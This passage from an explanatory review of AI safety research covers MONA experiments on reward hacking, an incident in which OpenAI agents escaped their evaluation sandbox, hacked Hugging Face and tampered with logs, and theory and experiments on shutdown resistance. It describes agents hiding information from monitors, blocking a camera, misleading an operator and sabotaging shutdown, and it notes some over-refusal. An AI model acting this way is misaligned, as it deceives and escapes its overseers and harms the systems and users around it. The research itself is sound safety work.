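Ordinary training favours the repeated case because its total is higher. MONA uses only the rating when it updates the first step, so it favours varied tests by a margin of 0.005.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary agents earned more training reward than MONA agents but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input. The MONA agent sorted the list. Both kinds of agent had tried easy tests during training, so the MONA agents didn't avoid the trick just because they never found it.

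Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues first had to weaken it by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, ordinary agents still learned the hack, but MONA agents had nothing new to learn. The researchers believe the prompt affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

In an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, Filan (2025) questioned why MONA worked here. A rater that judged only correctness would score easy tests and varied tests the same, so nothing in MONA would favour the varied ones. Lindner agreed that the rater probably favours more thorough tests, and called this the likely main reason that MONA agents wrote them. The team had not run the experiment with a rater that checks only correctness. He added that a human overseer would also find ten copies of a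 trivial test odd, and that both methods used the same rater.

Lindner's second point means the comparison still holds, because the rater's leaning alone can't explain why ordinary agents wrote easy tests and MONA agents did not. Filan's objection limits what the comparison shows. Removing the path takes away the reward for setting up a hack, but whether the agent then does something useful depends on the overseer scoring the better action at least slightly higher.

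MONA agents also sometimes wrote code with a special case for each test. That hack needs only one step, so MONA does not protect against it. The length penalty kept the hack from increasing the agents' total reward.

### A loan officer that hides its reasons

In the second environment, the agent reads a loan application and rewrites it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor, another language model, penalises any reference to nationality.

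The researchers generated the applications so that cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that uses only cash flow can therefore average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that gets nationality past the monitor can average 1.

Ordinary agents scored close to 1 and MONA agents about 0.4, and the monitor rarely penalized either. To check the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct decision. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and to infer it from that tone when deciding.

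Because the researchers intervened on the variable in question, this evidence is stronger than the difference in scores. However, it shows less clearly that the agents learned to evade a monitor. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it, although an optimal agent would have stated it openly to collect the bonus. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it explored.

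They also restored the missing path by giving the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, instead of asking a model to judge it, and using the reward from the resulting decision as approval. Training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on an outcome. The hack returned because a summary that hinted at nationality led the frozen model to the high-reward decision.

The loan experiment is the best evidence in the paper for the causal analysis. Agents used nationality when there was a path from the summary to the decision's reward, but not when that path was removed. They used it again when the researchers restored a similar path through the approval, which a shorter optimisation horizon alone would not explain.

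### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward for each. This is sensor tampering, and it takes several steps before it increases the agent's reward.

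Because the grid is small, Farquhar and colleagues could compute policies exactly for every optimisation horizon from one step to the full 50. The fully myopic agent with good approval pushed in one box. Agents blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without the hack. If blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead before they started blocking it.

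They also trained neural networks with PPO. The released results give these rates, according to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, approval from a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Assuming a perfect overseer is generous, because the researchers derived its approval from a policy they had already optimised for the intended task. The approval could therefore give the agent the value of every move.

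MONA could prevent hacks by steering an agent away from them early on or by not rewarding them when the agent tries them. To rule out the first explanation, a further experiment started training from a network that always blocked the camera. MONA still removed the behaviour, in about as many steps as an untrained network needed to learn the task. The researchers plotted the best of three runs and report that the others looked similar. So a habit acquired under the old reward can fade once the path is removed, at least if training continues and the habit now lowers reward.

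### The cost, and an experiment that failed

MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, since it doesn't maximise the total. In the loan environment, ordinary training earned about 0.6 more per application, all of it from using nationality. In other tasks, the extra reward could come from doing the task better. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it.

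The size of the loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the true future value under an optimal policy, MONA learns an optimal policy. If approval equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation and an overseer who can estimate future value accurately. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward is enough.

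They also describe an environment that they left out of the main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and both could profit by agreeing who would win each one at a low price. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce this collusion and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the agents did try various forms of collusion and earned more when they succeeded, but they always returned to competitive bidding. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, in which both agents changed during training and episodes were much longer.

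Ordinary training produced no hack in the auctions, so they could not test whether MONA removes one. They do show that behaviour cannot always be predicted from a diagram, because the agents found a path to a higher reward but training did not make them follow it.

### Attempts to reproduce MONA

The only reproduction to date appears to be a partial one by Heath, an independent researcher. Heath reran the exact calculations for the camera grid but took the PPO rates in the table from the original team's released data instead of training new agents at full length. The two language-model environments have no independent replication.

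Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the difference between these probabilities. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of camera-blocking is very weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

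Readers of the blog post about the paper by Farquhar and colleagues pointed out two gaps in the evidence. One asked for tests on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers agreed, and said they had tried more realistic settings but found multi-step reinforcement learning on language models very difficult at the time. Another reader asked whether MONA does better than having the overseer choose the actions. The researchers replied that the agents' true performance improved during training, which suggests that it does, but they had not run that comparison.

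Filan also raised an argument from Richard Ngo's 2020 essay on myopic training, that an overseer who approves an action has to predict where it will lead and may be wrong. An author who approves the first paragraph of a book because the book seems likely to sell well could be approving the start of propaganda. A myopic agent would then learn to pursue harmful long-term plans one approved step at a time. The causal analysis does not rule this out, because the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval.

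### The same reward under a different description

MONA changes which rewards an action gets credit for. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model's behaviour also changed when they altered something that isn't on the path to reward. Their study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), used coding tasks from the company's real training process. They chose tasks with known grading weaknesses and gave a model information about such weaknesses, either in prompts or in additional training documents. The model learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning.

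The model also began to misbehave where no grader was involved. It cooperated with malicious requests, and in one evaluation it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of trials. The researchers then changed one line of the training instructions to present exploiting the grader as acceptable. The model still exploited it more than 99% of the time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

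In a diagram of this training, the task description is a chance node with an information link to the model's decision and no effect on the score. The path from the model's action through the grader to the reward is the same under either description, so the diagram makes the same prediction for both. During training, the model did exploit the grader under both descriptions. The graphical test also rules out a response incentive on the description, so some optimal policy ignores it.

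But the test doesn't show that training will find that policy. Many policies exploit the grader equally well but behave differently outside the training tasks. According to the researchers, a model that exploits a grader against instructions also learns to act like an assistant that does forbidden things, while a model with permission to exploit it does not. The diagram has the same arrows in both cases. An incentive analysis can identify the exploit that training will reward, but predicting the behaviour that comes with it requires studying how the network generalises.

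The learning rule can make a similar difference. In experiments from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalties stopped a language model from using the hacks that a monitor detected, but the model still learned the undetected ones. The paper proposes GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's reports to control how training changes the network. A diagram showing only the reward and its causes would be the same with or without GRAFT.

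### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and states that the models had reduced safeguards. It describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

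Early accounts suggested that the agents were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark used in the evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a later investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents developed a cheat within four hours that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated results, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. METR concluded that the motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked,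 according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company's website.

These motives correspond to different parts of a tampering diagram. An agent that finds the answers can earn a high score without touching the scorer or learning anything about it. An agent that studies the scorer treats the implemented reward function as having value of information. Getting the scorer to accept a result it should reject is closest to reward-input tampering, since the agent changes the evidence the scoring program receives but not the program itself.

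This does not count as a confirmed prediction. Researchers had argued for years that capable agents could gain by interfering with whatever measures their success, but nobody had predicted which agents would do it under which conditions, and there was no comparison group without a way to reach the scorer. The 1,200 agents also can't be treated as independent observations, because they shared a message board through which one agent's idea could spread to the rest.

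A score in an evaluation need not update the network, so the behaviour may have come from earlier training, and the diagram of the evaluation may not be the relevant one. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the incident. Thexoutside investigation's scope did not reach back to May, though sources differ on the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's web version of the investigation (2026) lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July.

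METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. One of its questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, is whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it. This is the main fact missing for an incentive analysis. If earlier training rewarded agents when a scorer accepted results they had obtained by cheating, then training strengthened the path in the incident's diagram. If it didn't, the agents generalised from something else, as the models in Anthropic's study did.

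Researchers could test the rival accounts of the motive in a properly isolated environment. They could give a complete description of the scorer to one group of agents but not to another, and keep the answers out of reach of both. If the agents mainly needed to understand the scorer, those with the description should make far fewer attempts to escape. If they were looking for answers, the description should make little difference.

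## Shutdown instructions and causal diagrams in language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

An off switch protects people only if the agent stops when someone uses it and that person knows when to use it. The gridworld experiments on interruption tested how learning algorithms respond to a switch, but included no person the agent could mislead. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) used causal influence diagrams to define what an agent must do for a person to stay in control of shutdown.

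### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep its user talking for as long as possible. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user has asked. The diagram contains the path D1 → H → D2 → S → U:

- D1 is what the agent does before the person decides whether to shut it down.
- H is the person's instruction, with H = 0 for a shutdown request.
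- D2 is the agent's response.
- S is whether the agent shuts down, along with any other agents it has created. S = 0 means that they all do.
- U is the person's utility, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

The utility in this diagram belongs to the person, whereas in the earlier diagrams it was whatever the agent maximised. The diagram separates D2 from S because an agent may try to shut down and fail, for instance if it has started copies that keep running.

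Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone intervenes to issue a shutdown request, the agent always shuts down.
- Vigilance: if E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H], then H = 0. Here pa_H is the information the person has. The agent must ensure that the person requests shutdown whenever, given that information, carrying on has a lower expected utility than stopping.
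- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than the neutral outcome.

Obedience is defined using an intervention, so it covers requests that the person would never make. An agent that would ignore a request on a Sunday is disobedient even if nobody works on Sundays. Caution excludes agents that make themselves indispensable. If an agent took over a hospital's power supply, switching it off could be worse than anything it did, so even a vigilant person might never ask it to shut down.

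Together, the conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. When continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other cases, the outcome is at least as good on average as stopping. The person's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping gives an expected utility of at least 0.

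### An obedient agent and an uninformed operator

Obedience alone does not guarantee this. In an appendix, Carey and Everitt describe an agent that manipulates a person and then follows their every instruction, leaving the person with an expected utility of −1/4. An invented example with the same result shows how this happens.

An agent is moving a shop's orders to a new computer system. Half the time the transfer goes well, and letting the agent continue is worth 1 to the operator. The other half it loses orders, and letting the agent continue is worth −3. Stopping is worth 0. If the operator can see the error log, they stop the agent exactly when it is losing orders, which gives an expected utility of 0.5.

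Now suppose the agent hides the log before the operator looks. The operator then learns of only half the failures, when a customer complains:

| Situation | Probability | Operator's instruction | What the agent does | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer going well | 0.5 | Continue | Continues | 1 |
| Losing orders, customer complains | 0.25 | Stop | Stops | 0 |
| Losing orders, nobody complains | 0.25 | Continue | Continues | −3 |

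The expected utility is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The agent is obedient and cautious, but the operator is no longer vigilant. When nobody complains, the transfer is going well with probability 2/3, so continuing has an expected utility of 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 3 = −1/3. A vigilant operator would stop the agent even without a complaint, but this one doesn't because he thinks the log would have shown any errors.

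The guarantee is modest, however. If losing orders reduced the operator's utility by only 1, letting the agent run when there was no complaint would have an expected utility of 1/3, so the operator would be right to do it. An agent that hid the log would then meet all three conditions. The operator's overall expected utility would be 0.25, which is better than stopping the agent every time but half what he would get with a visible log.

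### Corrigibility and changes of mind

Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition of corrigibility depends partly on an agent's intentions, because a corrigible agent must not attempt to manipulate its programmers. Shutdown instructability depends only on behaviour and its consequences, so experimenters can test it without knowing how the agent works internally.

Shutdown instructability also permits some manipulation that corrigibility forbids. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the overall result is good enough, a vigilant person need not shut it down. Whether an agent meets the definition also depends on the person overseeing it, so the same agent could be shutdown instructable with an attentive operator but not with a distracted one.

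An agent could instead work out for itself when it should stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it always stops when the person's information implies that stopping is better, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment combined with caution also guarantees an expected utility of at least 0. But a shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then disobey. The user would get the right result until they changed their mind and simply wanted the chatbot to obey.

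Alex Turner had proposed testing control by asking what would happen if people's preferences changed. An agent is non-obstructive if, after such a change, letting it act would still be at least as good as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction under all changes that don't make the person less vigilant. Shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction under these changes.

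*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. An agent can meet this definition even if it first delays shutdown or improperly influences the decision, as the paper acknowledges.

### How earlier proposals fare

Carey and Everitt compared three existing proposals and added one of their own:

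| Proposal | What the agent optimises | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility indifference | Its normal utility, with a correction that balances the shutdown case | Obeys the requests that actually occur, with vigilance and caution | Indifference keeps the person vigilant and the agent able to stop; caution costs nothing |
| Causal indifference | Its normal utility under do(H = 1) plus a shutdown utility under do(H = 0) | Shutdown instructability | Indifference keeps the person vigilant and the agent cautious; obedience is possible |
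| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The person's utility, which it infers from their behaviour | Shutdown alignment | The agent learns the person's preferences exactly, knows what they know and controls its own shutdown; the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown |
| Constrained optimisation | Any reward, subject to the three conditions | Shutdown instructability | Some policy meets the conditions, and designers can calculate whether each policy does |

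Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, fixes one fault of utility indifference. It gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown routine working, because part of the agent's score comes from a world where someone has asked it to stop. But neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to inform the operator, so an agent of either kind would hide an error log if that saved a little time.

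Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can fail when the agent is wrong about the person. In Carey and Everitt's example, a person wants one of three options, and the agent can garble their request so that it names the next option. An agent that expects this can decode the request and earn slightly more than 2/3 on average. If the request was in fact accurate, decoding it always gives the wrong option, for an average of −2/3. An agent that follows the request without garbling it earns 2/3 in both cases.

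Constrained optimisation avoids these failures almost by definition, since the designers impose the conditions directly. But vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could have the agent maximise it and would have much less need for shutdown instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or penalising large and irreversible effects. They proved their results but ran no experiments, so they don't show how closely such methods would meet the conditions in practice.

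### Language models asked to stop during a task

In July 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI agents, reported experiments on whether language models allow themselves to be shut down. Each model worked through a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that its computer would soon shut down, which would prevent it from finishing.

OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow one. The researchers then varied the instructions:

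- When they told models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes prevented it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.
- One version read "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task". OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs.
- Moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, which OpenAI trains its models to put first, increased resistance.
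- Warning models that they would "never run again" increased resistance in every model tested.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a reply by the company's interpretability team. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

| Condition | Complied at once | Explanation it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% | Finishing the task or self-preservation |
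| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% | Instructions matter, but the task still competes with them |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% | Ambiguous priorities |
| Same instruction, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% | Ambiguous priorities; against a strong survival drive |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% | Conflict with the task |

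The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each in the last three conditions, and both complied every time.

The team counted any action except immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to submit answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7% figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The instruction that produced 100% compliance also explained which action counted as complying, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowing the priority from the effect of knowing what to do.

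Wording also explains part of the disagreement between Google DeepMind and Palisade. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than the instructions it had written itself. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere.

### What a diagram would have predicted

Neither team derived its predictions from a causal influence diagram, so these are indirect tests. One can draw the diagram afterwards by supposing that the model's objective is to finish the maths. The diagram then has a path from the model's decision through the shutdown and the task to its utility, so an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown is possible. If the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers, the shutdown can no longer affect the task, so there is no such path and no incentive.

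A model that valued its own survival would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown, because its diagram would include a path from shutdown to utility that does not pass through the task. The two diagrams therefore give different predictions for the last condition in the table. The 100% compliance in that condition fits the first diagram and is evidence against a strong survival drive, at least in this environment.

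An analyst can't predict the effect of clearer instructions from the diagram's arrows alone. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to the model and disobeying reduces that value by c. Preventing the shutdown is worth 1 − c and complying is worth 0, so an optimal agent prevents the shutdown only if c is below 1. A clearer instruction raises c without changing any arrow. To predict 84% compliance instead of 7%, an analyst would need to know c for each wording and why the same model behaves differently from run to run.

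In this simple model, the two explanations are compatible. The task gives the language model something to gain by staying on, and the unclear instruction does not outweigh that gain. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on the DeepMind post, arguing that the language model may recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions. A member of the team replied that the results fit instruction-following plus a narrow motive to finish the assigned task, and were no longer evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

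The effect of Palisade's "never run again" warning is harder to explain by the task alone, because the shutdown prevents the model from finishing with or without the warning. The increase in resistance could come from a preference for survival, but Palisade thinks the models probably realised that the situation was fictional. A more informative experiment would give the warning after the model had submitted its answers, without any instruction about priorities. A model that cared only about the task would then have nothing to gain by resisting.

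### Later shutdown tests

Palisade later tested 13 models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they weren't instructed to allow it. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction clarified that shutdown mattered more than the task, and in 2% when the shutdown instruction was given priority over all others.

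Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because the study used one harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Palisade Research has since demonstrated the behaviour on a physical robot. Explicit instructions again reduced resistance in simulated trials of that set-up, but did not eliminate it.

Researchers have also tried to remove the conflicting instructions that complicated the maths experiments. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a 2026 follow-up to the DeepMind work, warns that such conflicts can produce behaviour that looks like evidence of a motive but is an artefact of the test.

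In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In some tasks, the shortcut kept a computer or training run from being shut down. They separately varied whether the shortcut was permitted, useful or necessary. The ten models tested took shortcuts or behaved similarly in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases.

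Models took the rule-breaking shortcut 15.7 percentage points more often when the official procedure was blocked, while telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect. A causal diagram allows an incentive to take the shortcut whether or not the official procedure is blocked, because the shortcut leads to success either way. Predicting the increase requires comparing the value of the two routes, since an agent can succeed without breaking a rule when the official one works.

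In *ShutdownMod*, the largest recent test, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and allowed models to check who was asking them to stop. The recordings came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real developer conversations. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

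In smaller runs, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted fake requests in files and data that the agents read, where stopping would be the mistake. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
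| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Whether an agent should stop depends on who sent the request, so if it can't see the source, checking the signature can have value of information. Much of the apparent resistance without the check may therefore have been caution about impostors. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the check, because the researchers also removed the named operator and the reminder to verify.

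Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of them came after the system had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models produced explanations that cited unfinished work, but these don't establish why the models continued.

In Carey and Everitt's terms, these experiments mostly test obedience. The researchers sent the request regardless of what the model had done beforehand, which is close to the intervention do(H = 0). Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant. The agent that hid the error log would pass for the same reason.

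### A diagram in the agent's prompt

A causal influence diagram can also be something the agent reads. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language models draw diagrams of their own tasks and consult them before acting. The method has three steps:

1. The model receives the task and a list of possible actions, and builds a diagram by calling functions from the PyCID library. A checking function looks for structural errors such as loops. The utility nodes cover both helpfulness and safety, for example "privacy violation".
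2. The program converts the diagram to text and adds it to the agent's prompt. The agent identifies which node matches its current stage, then reasons about how to act safely and helpfully.
3. After each action, the model can revise the diagram to include what it has learned. The agent then returns to step 2.

In one test, a user asked a phone agent to share their latest message, which contained a verification code. GPT-4o anticipated the privacy violation and asked for consent when it was given the diagram. When it was given an ordinary safety prompt instead, it noted that the message was sensitive but still shared it.

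The researchers tested four models against a basic prompt and each benchmark's own safety prompt. On RedCode-Exec, which contains 4,050 cases of risky code, the results were:

| Model | Refused: basic / safety prompt / diagram | Harmful code succeeded: basic / safety prompt / diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% / 30.8% / 46.9% | 69.9% / 54.2% / 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% / 26.0% / 48.2% | 73.1% / 45.7% / 33.6% |
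| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% / 42.3% / 50.7% | 64.4% / 42.9% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% / 22.3% / 34.8% | 73.4% / 59.9% / 52.1% |

The comparison used 35 high-risk and 35 low-risk phone tasks from MobileSafetyBench. GPT-4o refused 80% of the high-risk tasks, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. On AgentHarm, with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts, it refused 86.9% of the harmful tasks, an improvement of 13 percentage points.

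The diagrams made the agents safer but also made each action cost about three times as much. Building them with a smaller model halved the cost on RedCode-Exec with similar results. Hahm and colleagues report no noticeable over-refusal on MobileSafetyBench, but they also report that GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer low-risk tasks, mainly because they asked permission to read messages. On AgentHarm, the agents also refused some harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones.

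Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared during the task. Without revisions, GPT-4o's refusal rate on MobileSafetyBench fell from 80% to 37.1%. On RedCode-Exec, where the risky code was visible from the start, the rate fell only from 46.9% to 46.4%.

These experiments test whether a diagram helps an agent make safer decisions, not whether it predicts the agent's incentives. The researchers told the model to include safety among its utilities, so the diagram describes what the agent should consider, which may differ from what its training rewarded. A diagram that misrepresents the agent's incentives could still help it avoid sharing a verification code.

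The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the causal arrows, because the diagram gave the agent a list of specific risks and prompted it to use more computation on them. A fairer control would give the agent the same nodes as a list without arrows, revise the list equally often and allow the same amount of computation. If the agent performed equally well, the benefit would come from the list.

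Malicious instructions can also corrupt the diagram. In ten further phone tasks, a message or post on the device contained such an instruction. GPT-4o resisted seven with the diagram and one with the safety prompt, while Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted one with the diagram and none with the safety prompt. Qwen resisted three in both cases. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the malicious text, then used those diagrams to choose their actions.
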